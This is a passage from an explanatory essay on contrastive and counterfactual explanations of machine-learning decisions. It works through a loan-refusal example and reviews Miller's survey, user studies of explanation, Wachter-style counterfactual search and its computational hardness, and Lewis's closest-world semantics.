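where A ⊨ B means that B is true whenever A is, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The three formulas together must be as short as possible, and if several solutions are equally short, the one with the longest χ wins. For the two applicants, θ is "debt is 10", θ′ is "debt is 4", and χ is "income is 40 and years in job are 2". The pair θ and θ′ has the form that Gijsbers wanted, "C rather than D". The shared part χ states openly what Lipton's answer takes for granted, that a debt of 10 leads to refusal only at that income and with that time in the job.

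For alternative questions, where there is no S′, Geibinger and colleagues give two definitions that can disagree. Their example is a classifier that labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. Under one definition, the answer is the smallest change that would have made the bird a seagull, which is for it to be small and have no pouch. Under the other, the answer is the shortest pair of reasons, which are the pouch for "pelican", and no pouch, small size and a grey wing for "seagull". The grey wing appears only because it takes fewer words than a white body and webbed feet, which this bird already has. The smallest change seems a better answer about this particular bird.

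Such explanations are hard to compute. A program has to decide whether a short explanation exists such that every possible input fitting it gets the stated verdict. Problems of this form, "there is something such that for everything…", make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which includes the better-known class NP. Geibinger and colleagues prove that the two-case problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The same holds for their two single-case problems when the answers must be plain lists of feature values. They leave the unrestricted versions open.

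Their program did produce answers for small decision trees, which classify things through a series of yes-or-no tests. One tree, four tests deep, sorted irises by species. It classified a flower as versicolor rather than virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide, given that they were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long. (According to the paper's prose, longer petals would have changed the classification, but its formulas change the width.) Such a tree already contains the corresponding events, since both species go through the same tests, and the answer only has to identify the test on which they differ.

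## Do people explain by contrast, and does contrast help them judge models?

Philosophers can propose rules for a good contrastive answer, but whether people follow them is a question for psychologists. For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, because he thought most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His main conclusions were that people explain by contrast, pick out one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and fit an explanation to what the listener already knows.

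### How people explain

Evidence that people explain by contrast includes an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned significantly more features, while the explainers concentrated on those that distinguished the categories. Software users also seem to think in contrasts. Miller cites Lim and Dey, who found that users of programs that respond to their surroundings often asked "why not?" questions.

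The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every "why?" contains an implied "rather than", and nothing above shows that it does. They think people often ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something has surprised them. An applicant who expected a loan and was refused would presumably ask a contrastive question.

Some of the evidence for selection comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people imagine events turning out differently. Participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They mentioned the route more often when it was unusual, and the departure time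 more often when he had left early. When they imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done. Similarly, the loan applicant's friends might blame her debt if most people they know owe 4, and her income if most people they know earn 52, although the lender's formula gives her the same result in either case.

One of the two claims in Miller's conclusion about probabilities is that statistics alone make a poor explanation. For example, a student who asks why he got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. The claim is plausible, but this example is not experimental evidence for it.

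The other claim, that people do not simply prefer the explanation most likely to be true, has been tested in experiments. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Lombrozo pointed out that they might just have thought three separate causes less likely than one. In her own experiments, she told participants how common each disease was, so they could work out that a combination of diseases was more likely than a single disease. The preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear. It weakened further when she told them the probability of the combination directly. Miller's heading for this finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", is therefore too strong, and he partly concedes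 this by adding that truth and likelihood are important.

Slugoski and colleagues studied the social side of explanation by giving participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to a partner they believed already knew about either George or the circumstances of the fight. They tended to cite whatever they thought the partner did not know.

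Irrelevant information can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. This effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random, which suggests they had assumed anything they were told must matter. A refusal letter that covers every field on the form could weaken the message about debt in the same way.

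### Should programs copy these habits?

Miller's main argument for applying these findings to machines is that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will expect the same kind of explanations from them as from each other. The argument is strongest for contrastive explanations. A program can use the foil to identify what the person expected, and therefore what she has not understood, and can give a shorter answer.

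Copying how people select and judge explanations is harder to defend. Some of Lombrozo's participants chose the simpler diagnosis when it was less likely to be correct, and a medical program that did the same would be wrong more often. An explanation can also satisfy people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Miller himself later cited work by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations containing no useful information still made people overconfident.

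The survey partly answers this objection by saying that a good explanation must be true, but that truth is not enough. A program can then choose among the causes that are likely to be real by favoring those that are simple and fit what the listener already believes. This is harmless in the loan example, where the lender misleads nobody by mentioning whichever of the three features the applicant will understand most easily. But Miller also allows that a less likely explanation may be better if it is more convincing and the goal is to make people trust a system. This concedes most of the objection, because a lender wants its customers' trust whether or not its model is trustworthy.

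One experiment in the survey also counts against very short explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Explanations that were correct and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when they got them. The statement that an income of 52 would have been enough is also correct but incomplete.

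Miller (2023) changed his emphasis in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, which asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller now likens contrastive explanation to Bluster's advice, because it gives reasons for the machine's recommendation and against every alternative. Someone who asks why another option is not the best learns its weaknesses but not its possible strengths.

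He calls the alternative "evaluative AI". In his example, a program analyses a picture of a skin lesion and narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. A doctor considering basal cell carcinoma can see that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. The doctor can still use contrast by asking for the evidence for one diagnosis rather than another.

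When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. That result is evidence of what people like, which was the kind of evidence in doubt. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He intends his proposal for fairly important, infrequent decisions for which a human is accountable, so it could help a loan officer who is still deciding on an application. It does not help an applicant who has already been refused and wants to know why.

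### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

An explanation might leave people more satisfied, help them predict what the model will do, improve the decisions they make with the model, or teach them something they can use without it. Few designers of counterfactual methods have tested for any of these effects. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) note that researchers had proposed more than 100 such methods, and cite a review by Keane and colleagues that found user tests in only 21% of 117 papers. About 7% tested the specific properties their authors claimed for the method.

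Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants first predicted the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

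Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would have given about 50%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, so the counterfactuals helped people predict the app, but only by about two more correct answers in every 40. The counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the causal explanations, even though the causal explanations contained less information. For example, "Because he drank 4 units" left out whether 3 would have been acceptable.

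The counterfactual and causal groups predicted the app about equally well, but the counterfactual group gave significantly higher ratings. Its average satisfaction score was 27.8, compared with 22.8 for the causal group, and its trust score was 26.2, compared with 20.2. These ratings alone would make counterfactuals seem far better than causal explanations. But the control group scored 25.9 for satisfaction and 23.1 for trust, not significantly below the counterfactual group. The causal explanations may have annoyed people more than the counterfactuals pleased them.

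An earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues review found a wider gap between how well people thought they understood a system and how well they performed. People using a simulated diabetes app said they understood it better when it gave contrastive rules, but they became no better at predicting the correct insulin dose. They also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Participants predicted more accurately when asked to consider a categorical feature, such as gender or a full stomach, than a continuous one, such as weight. From the first round to the second, they improved on the categorical features but not on the continuous ones, whichever explanation they had read. The number of values a feature can take may matter more here than its type. In the materials, drinking time had 60 values and weight had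 36, while gender and stomach fullness had two each.

Designers of counterfactual methods had generally treated categorical and continuous features alike. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that a credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than that it must rise from 3.4 to 4.6. The loan applicant's three features are all continuous. "You would have needed a high income" is easier for her to understand than "you would have needed 52", but it does not tell her how much more she needed.

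### Deciding better and learning

Tests of Miller's newer proposal have produced conflicting results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when a program gave evidence for and against each hypothesis than when it recommended an answer or only explained one. They also relied on the program less, though they were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

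Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate, from 20 facts about each of four strangers, the probability that the stranger earned more than the median income. He scored each estimate by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. People who could call up evidence for and against averaged 0.230. Those with no help averaged 0.200, and those who saw only the model's own estimate averaged 0.173. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the evidence made people worse, but it found no sign that the evidence helped. The evidence slowed people down, from about 41 seconds per stranger to 52. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evidence group looked at both sides every time.

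The two experiments differed in several ways. Le and colleagues' participants sorted houses into three price bands using six features, and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz's model was also not much better than his unaided participants, scoring 0.178 on the same strangers, so it could not help them much.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested contrast more directly. Its 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it suits her fitness and that she likes groups. The contrastive explanation says that many people would choose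 resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted this foil with a second model trained on the choices of people working without help.

Each participant made five choices alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, then five more alone. After adjusting for how well people did at the start, those who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil chose correctly 47% of the time in the last five, compared with 39% for ordinary explanations and 32% for no AI. The gain over ordinary explanations was statistically significant, but it was less than half a correct choice out of five, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

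When participants chose first and the AI then compared its choice with theirs, they scored 43%, which was not significantly better than with ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to choose. This is surprising if contrast works by answering the question a person has, because her own first choice should then be the ideal foil. Participants scored 41% when the foil was picked at random, and the predicted foil's advantage over a random one fell just short of significance. The benefit may therefore have come partly from comparing any two reasonable options.

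Contrast did not improve people's decisions while the AI was helping. They were right 56% of the time with predicted foils and 58% with ordinary explanations, compared with 31% without AI. The AI was right in 71% of cases (10 of 14), so people would have done better by following it every time. When it was wrong, they accepted its suggestion 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. One reason may be that in these cases the researchers had made the foil an even worse choice than the AI's, so the comparison gave people no better option.

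Moreover, participants learned which exercises suit which people, not how the AI worked. The explanations were contrastive but not counterfactual, because they didn't describe how Natalie would have had to differ for the AI to recommend resistance training. Their success is therefore no evidence that telling the loan applicant about an income of 52 would teach her anything about lending. Participants also couldn't tell how much they had learned. Among those who had help from the AI, the correlation between how competent they felt and how well they did afterwards was 0.01.

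## How is a counterfactual explanation found?

For the loan model, we can find the income of 52 by subtraction alone. Subtraction doesn't work for a neural network, so a program has to search for the nearest valid counterfactual.

### The search

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit past examples. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the x′ that minimises

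λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term penalizes missing the target, and the distance function d penalizes moving away from x. The positive number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second. If λ is small, leaving the input unchanged gives the lowest total penalty. The program therefore solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

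Suppose only the applicant's income can change, the target score is 40, and the distance is the rise in income, t. The program then minimises λ(12 − t)² + t. If λ is 1/24 or less, the best t is 0. Above that, it is 12 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, income rises by 7 and the score reaches 35. With λ = 1 the score is 39.5, and with λ = 10 it is 39.95. As λ grows, the income approaches 52 but never reaches it, so the score stays below 40 and the lender still refuses the applicant. To avoid reporting such a result, the program can aim for a score slightly above 40 or check the lender's decision first.

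No formula gives the best t for a neural network. The program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the whole expression changes as each feature changes, and takes many small steps that lower its value. These steps can end at a low point that is not the lowest one, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other low points can serve as alternative explanations. The program normally needs access to the model's weights to compute the gradient, although the applicant does not need that access.

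### Two demonstrations

The choice of d has a large effect on the answer. Euclidean distance squares each change before adding them up, so it favours many small changes over one big one. If a thousand pounds and a year count as equal steps, the approved application nearest to the applicant's has an income of 40.57, 4.29 years in the job and a debt of 8.86. Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, so the nearest approved application changes only the feature that earns the most points per step. Here, that means five years in the job, with income and debt unchanged.

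Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction, which is 0 on the network's scale. With plain Euclidean distance, the search returned impossible values for race, which is coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. Dividing each change by how much the feature varies among students brought the grades into a realistic range, but race was still a fraction. The fractions disappeared only when the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1.

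Wachter and colleagues' final version used Manhattan distance, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of people's values from the median value). None of the counterfactuals for the five students in the published table changed earlier grades. One black student had an exam score of 28 and a prediction of −0.77, and the counterfactual changed the score to 33.5 and the student's race to white. A white student with a prediction of 0.17 would have needed a lower exam score, 34 instead of 39, because the target was the average grade rather than a good one. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but that the prediction may still depend on race when the counterfactual doesn't change it.

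The other demonstration used medical records of women of Pima heritage, with eight features including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. A similar network predicted each woman's risk of diabetes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search looked for altered inputs with a predicted risk of 0.5. It used the same weighted Manhattan distance and kept every value within the range seen in the training data. For two of the three women reported, the counterfactual changed only the insulin level, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. The third needed a glucose level of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three altered inputs had a predicted risk of 0.51, slightly off the target, as λ allows.

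### Restricting the answer

Later methods add requirements to the basic search. Besides changing few features, a counterfactual may have to change only features that a person can change and describe a case that could plausibly exist. Karimi and colleagues found that many of the methods they surveyed supported only some of these requirements.

Features that can't change are easy to handle. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a gradient search can treat the slope for such a feature as zero, so no step moves it. The search can also bring any value that leaves its permitted range back inside. If the applicant can't wait three years, the program holds her time in the job fixed, and the Manhattan search cuts her debt to 4 instead.

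Plausibility is harder, because values that are each normal can form an unlikely combination. For example, someone with no income, 15 years in the job and a debt of 10 scores exactly 40, but few people work unpaid for 15 years. Some programs accept only inputs that resemble the training data, or choose among real past cases. Others search through a compressed description of the data that a second network has learned, so their answers also depend on how good that network is.

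### Guaranteeing the nearest answer

A gradient search can't determine whether a nearer counterfactual exists among inputs it hasn't checked, but an exact solver can. One approach translates the model into logical constraints and uses the solver to check whether any input within a distance k of the original gets the desired verdict. For the applicant, with unweighted Manhattan distance, such an input exists for k = 4 but not for k = 2. Checking values in between narrows the minimum distance to 3, the three extra years. No nearer counterfactual can exist, because each negative result covers every possible input within that distance. Karimi and colleagues list a method called MACE that relies on a logic solver and needs full access to the model.

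Genetic algorithms, such as CERTIFAI in the same list, lack the guarantee. They start with a varied population of altered applications, keep those that are approved and close to the original, mix and mutate them, and repeat. They need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models without a gradient.

The time needed to find a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest depends on the model. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. The problem takes only polynomial time for a decision tree, or for a single weighted sum with a threshold, like the loan model. It is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks and for groups of models that decide together, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. For models that classify a case by its most similar past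 cases, the problem with continuous features is hard under Manhattan distance but easy under Euclidean distance.

Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer for networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, or models based on similar cases. For any polynomial p, such an algorithm will sometimes return an answer whose total penalty is more than 2^p(n) times the lowest possible, where n is the size of the model. The penalty is essentially the expression that Wachter and colleagues minimise, so it can be high because the answer misses the target or because it is far from the original input.

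These proofs assume that every feature is binary, and the case of continuous features, like the applicant's, remains largely open. They also concern the worst case, and the search may be much easier on a typical lender's network. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers look for reasonable counterfactuals instead of insisting on the best one. That seems sensible, but a lender that does so should not tell an applicant that it has found the *smallest* change that would have got her the loan.

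### What has to stay absent

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what a patient does not have. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of phlegm and chills makes flu more likely. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, built a search for such "pertinent negatives", the smallest additions to an input that would change its class. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. A companion search finds "pertinent positives", the smallest part of the input that is enough by itself to give the same class.

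To keep additions to an image realistic, the search uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical examples and rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds strange images badly, so the search penalizes the difference between an altered image and its rebuilt version.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats finding a pertinent negative as equivalent to finding a counterfactual, but Dhurandhar and colleagues' version has two restrictions. First, the program, not the person asking, picks the foil, since any other class will do. Second, the search may only add things, so absence must be clearly defined. In an image of a white digit on a black background, black pixels count as absent. On a loan form, the obvious choice is zero, but it works poorly. Three more years in the job could be a pertinent negative for the applicant, but a smaller debt could not, because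 it takes something away. Her pertinent positive would be empty, since someone with no income, no job and no debt scores 0 and is refused too.

### Features that fix the verdict and features that can flip it

Researchers who treat models as logical formulas often ask only which features matter, not what their new values should be. Suppose the applicant wants a starter loan, for which the lender uses the same formula but accepts applications only from people with incomes of up to 50 and no more than 4 years in their jobs, so an income of 52 is no longer possible. She can still get the loan by paying off debt alone. Raising her income to 50 adds only 10 points and more time in the job adds at most 8, so neither is enough alone, but the two together are. The minimal sets of features that can flip the decision are therefore {debt} and {income, years}.

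Some sets of features are enough to fix the verdict, whatever values the other features take. With a debt of 10 and an income of 40, she scores at most 36 even after 4 years in the job. With a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, she scores at most 38. The minimal fixing sets are {debt, income} and {debt, years}.

Each fixing set shares at least one feature with every flipping set, and no longer would if any feature were removed from it. Flipping sets relate to fixing sets in the same way. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using a 1980s theorem about diagnosing faults. In the paper's terms, a fixing set answers "why?" and a flipping set answers "why not?". Part of the reason for the relationship is that if a fixing set had no feature in common with some flipping set, one could hold the first constant, vary the second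 and change a verdict that was supposed to be fixed. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can therefore work out all the sets of the other.

A flipping set guarantees only that *some* new values will change the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger kind of counterfactual that guarantees the new decision across a range of cases. For example, with no debt and an income of 40, the applicant would get the loan however long she had been in her job. A debt of 4 is enough only if her income and her time in the job both stay at least as high as they are. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these stronger counterfactuals generally needed no more changes than ordinary ones.

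### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The same minimisation finds both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent.

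Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but see two differences in practice. The distance functions used to make adversarial examples tend to spread tiny changes over many pixels, whereas an explanation should change only a few features. The altered images also seem to lie just outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, and that they differ in whether the changed features have meaning, as income does but a single pixel doesn't.

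Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He imagines a perfect image classifier. One can still ask for the image nearest to a given 3 that it would label a 9, and that image will really be a 9. This classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, that a counterfactual has to be the nearest alternative, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough. An alternative that is not the nearest may include unnecessary changes. For example, an applicant might read that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man, when the higher salary alone would have been enough.

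The argument about the perfect classifier works if adversarial examples are errors by definition, but Altmeyer and colleagues define them by the size of the change instead. Freiesleben's test is also hard to apply to loans. People can look at an altered digit and say what it is, but the right verdict on a hypothetical applicant with an income of 52 presumably depends on whether she would repay, which nobody can observe.

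The distinction may matter less than it seems when the goal is to explain a decision. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. If a model responds to pets, "you would have got the loan with two more pets" is true and reveals something about the model. A program that leaves out this counterfactual and gives a sensible one about salary instead makes the model look better than it is.

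### Changing the model instead

Altmeyer and colleagues similarly object that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model whose decisions implausible changes would also flip. They propose changing how the model is trained. During training, the program repeatedly searches for counterfactuals for some training examples and penalises the model when the finished counterfactuals differ from real members of the target class. It also saves half-finished counterfactuals, in which no feature has changed much, and trains the model to classify them correctly.

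They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets. On average, counterfactuals became 16% more plausible on one measure and 25% more plausible on another. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On two real credit datasets, the first measure improved by about 10%, and on census data it barely changed. The models also became harder to fool with adversarial examples.

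The researchers also barred changes to certain features, such as age, and measured how far the other features had to move to change the decision. This distance fell by 18% on average, but it fell by 66% on one of the credit datasets and rose by 18% on the other. It rose by 35% on handwritten digits, and the researchers attribute this to the ordinary model, which was so easy to fool that tiny, meaningless changes were enough.

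A lender could use this kind of training to explain its future decisions better. The training would not help the applicant understand why she was refused, because that decision came from the model before it was retrained.

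## What makes one alternative closer than another?

The result of a search for the nearest valid counterfactual depends on what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophers, who were already using closeness to decide when statements about what would have happened are true. Wachter and colleagues used the phrase to mean the smallest change to the world that would bring about the desired outcome, which differs from what it meant to Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals is the best known.

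### Lewis's closest worlds

A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. In a 1973 essay, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis proposed roughly that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. He explains that we can't imagine a world that differs from ours only in A, because no such world exists. If Caesar had not crossed the Rubicon, his ambitions, his orders or the sound of the oars would also have been different.

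Lewis accepted that similarity is vague, because counterfactuals are vague too. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, would he have used the atom bomb or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on the conversation. Lewis thought people usually understand each other because they share expectations about which similarities matter.

The philosopher Kit Fine raised a problem for Lewis's account. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, at least if the button worked. But a world in which the signal fails on its way to the rockets seems much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the account seems to make the statement false.

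Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that counterfactuals depend on a different kind of similarity from the one that first strikes us. He assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic and compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button:

- The past is the same as ours until a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, a small "miracle" by the standards of our laws. He presses the button and the holocaust follows.
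- Nothing breaks our laws, so the whole past has to be different.
- A second small miracle stops the signal. Life goes on much as before, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and there is less gin in his bottle.
- A huge miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace of what he did.

The statement about the holocaust is true only if the first of these worlds is the closest. Lewis therefore ranked the criteria for closeness. The most important is to avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to maximize the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts has "little or no importance". He was unsure which, because different examples seemed to support different answers.

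Feature distance measures this last kind of similarity, approximate match. For example, it measures how closely an income of 52 matches an income of 40. Methods that change as few features as possible come closer to Lewis's idea of perfect match, but he meant a match across whole stretches of history rather than between a few numbers on a form.

Paul Horwich objected to Lewis's ranking because he found it mysterious that people should have evolved such a baroque notion instead of using ordinary similarity. Elga (2001) argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis does not reliably produce the asymmetry he intended, in which the future depends on the past but not the reverse. Neither objection shows that the distance between two loan applications is the right kind of similarity.

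### Finding an antecedent

Lewis's account and the search also work in opposite directions. Lewis starts with an antecedent, such as "her income was 52", and asks what follows. In the closest world where the applicant earns 52, her job, her debt and the lender's formula are unchanged, so the lender approves her. It also approves her in the closest world where she has been in her job for five years, and in the closest world where she owes 4, so all three counterfactuals are true.

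The search starts with the loan approval and looks for a change to the application that would lead to it. Several changes may work, and closeness is used only to select which one to report. A lender with a poorly chosen distance function can therefore still give the applicant a true explanation, though it may not be the one she needs.

The search does not fit Lewis's usual reading of counterfactuals, even with approval as the antecedent. On that reading, "if the lender had approved her, her income would have been 52" is false, because her application would have been the same and a small miracle, such as a glitch in the lender's computer, would have led to the approval.

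### Three distances, three answers

Any one of three changes would have raised the applicant's score to 40. Suppose the typical spread among the lender's applicants is £8,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and £6,000 for debt. The table gives the size of each change in raw units (thousands of pounds or years), as a percentage of her current value, and as a multiple of the typical spread.

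| Change | Raw units | Percentage | Typical spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up from 40 to 52 | 12 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Years in job up from 2 to 5 | 3 | 150% | 1.5 |
| Debt down from 10 to 4 | 6 | 60% | 1 |

Of the three changes, the extra years are nearest when measured in raw units, the higher income in percentages, and the smaller debt in typical spreads. With Euclidean distance in raw units, the nearest alternative is instead a small change to all three features.

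These measures give different results because each weighs the features differently. In raw units, a year in the job counts as much as £1,000 of income. In percentages, a year is half her current time in the job, so it counts as much as half her income, or £20,000. In typical spreads, it counts as much as £4,000.

Raw units are the hardest to defend. If the lender recorded time in months, three years would become 36 units and the smaller debt would be the nearest change, although nothing about the applicant or the model had changed. Measuring changes in typical spreads avoids this problem, but makes the distances depend on other people's data. At a branch where the typical spread of debts was 3 instead of 6, the change in debt would count as 2 spreads, and income and years would tie for nearest at 1.5 spreads.

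### Ties and missing minima

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, which preceded Lewis's, assumed that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis objected with the example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and if nothing favours either possibility, two worlds tie for closest. Lewis holds that a counterfactual is true only if its consequence is true in all the closest worlds. "They would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" are then both false, but "they would have been French or Italian" is true.

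The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* describes Stalnaker's reply that it is vague which world is closest. On his view, neither of the simple statements is definitely true or definitely false. He and Lewis still agree that the "or" statement is true. By analogy, a program at the branch where income and years tie should report both changes, because there is no reason to call either one *the* nearest.

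Sometimes there is no closest alternative. Suppose the lender approved only scores strictly above 40. A raise of 12 would not be enough, but 12.1 would be, and so would 12.01 and 12.001. For every raise that is enough, a smaller one is also enough, so there is no smallest sufficient raise. Lewis rejected the limit assumption, which is that a closest alternative always exists. His example was being over seven feet tall. If there is no closest world where he is over seven feet tall, then anything is trivially true in "every closest world" of this kind, including that he bumps his head on the sky.

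His final definition therefore compares worlds without mentioning a closest one. A counterfactual is true if A is impossible, or if some world where A and C are both true is closer than any world where A is true and C is false. If only income could differ, it is true that the applicant would have earned less than 53 if she had been approved, because 52.5 is closer to 40 than any income of 53 or more. But it is also true that she would have earned less than 52.1, less than 52.01, and so on, and no income above 52 satisfies all of these conditions.

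Stalnaker replied that in most conversations, differences below some threshold don't count. This works well for the lender if it records money to the nearest penny, because the smallest sufficient raise is then £12,000.01.

### Miracles, interventions and backtracking

A counterfactual also needs an account of how the difference came about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced Lewis's miracles with interventions on a structural causal model, a set of variables that each have an equation relating their value to the others. An intervention sets one variable from outside, overriding its equation, and leaves the background conditions unchanged. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps every equation and changes the background conditions.

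Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with Pearl's example of a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. If we intervene to stop only one rifleman from shooting, the other still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack from his not shooting, we infer that the captain did not signal and the court did not order the execution, so the prisoner lives.

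According to psychological research that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly don't when asked about its effects. Lewis allowed backtracking in special contexts, though he set it aside in his 1979 paper.

Searching for a counterfactual explanation resembles backtracking because we ask what would have had to be different for the applicant to be approved. Intervening on the verdict can't answer this, since her application would stay the same. Wachter and colleagues described their approach as closer to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" than to Lewis's miracles. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the approach involves neither intervention nor backtracking, because it holds all other features fixed even when some depend on the one that changes.

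They suggest explaining a decision by the most probable input that would have led to the other verdict. Suppose each of the applicant's features could have varied independently, following a bell curve centred on its actual value, with the same typical spreads of 8, 2 and 6. She would then most likely have scored 40 with an income of about 42.8, 2.7 years in the job and a debt of 6.8. This changes all three features, though they would also allow a limit on how many features an explanation may mention.

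This approach replaces distance with probability, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this a design choice that can depend on context and the modeller's assumptions, and they show that different choices can give different answers.

### Can we add similarities together?

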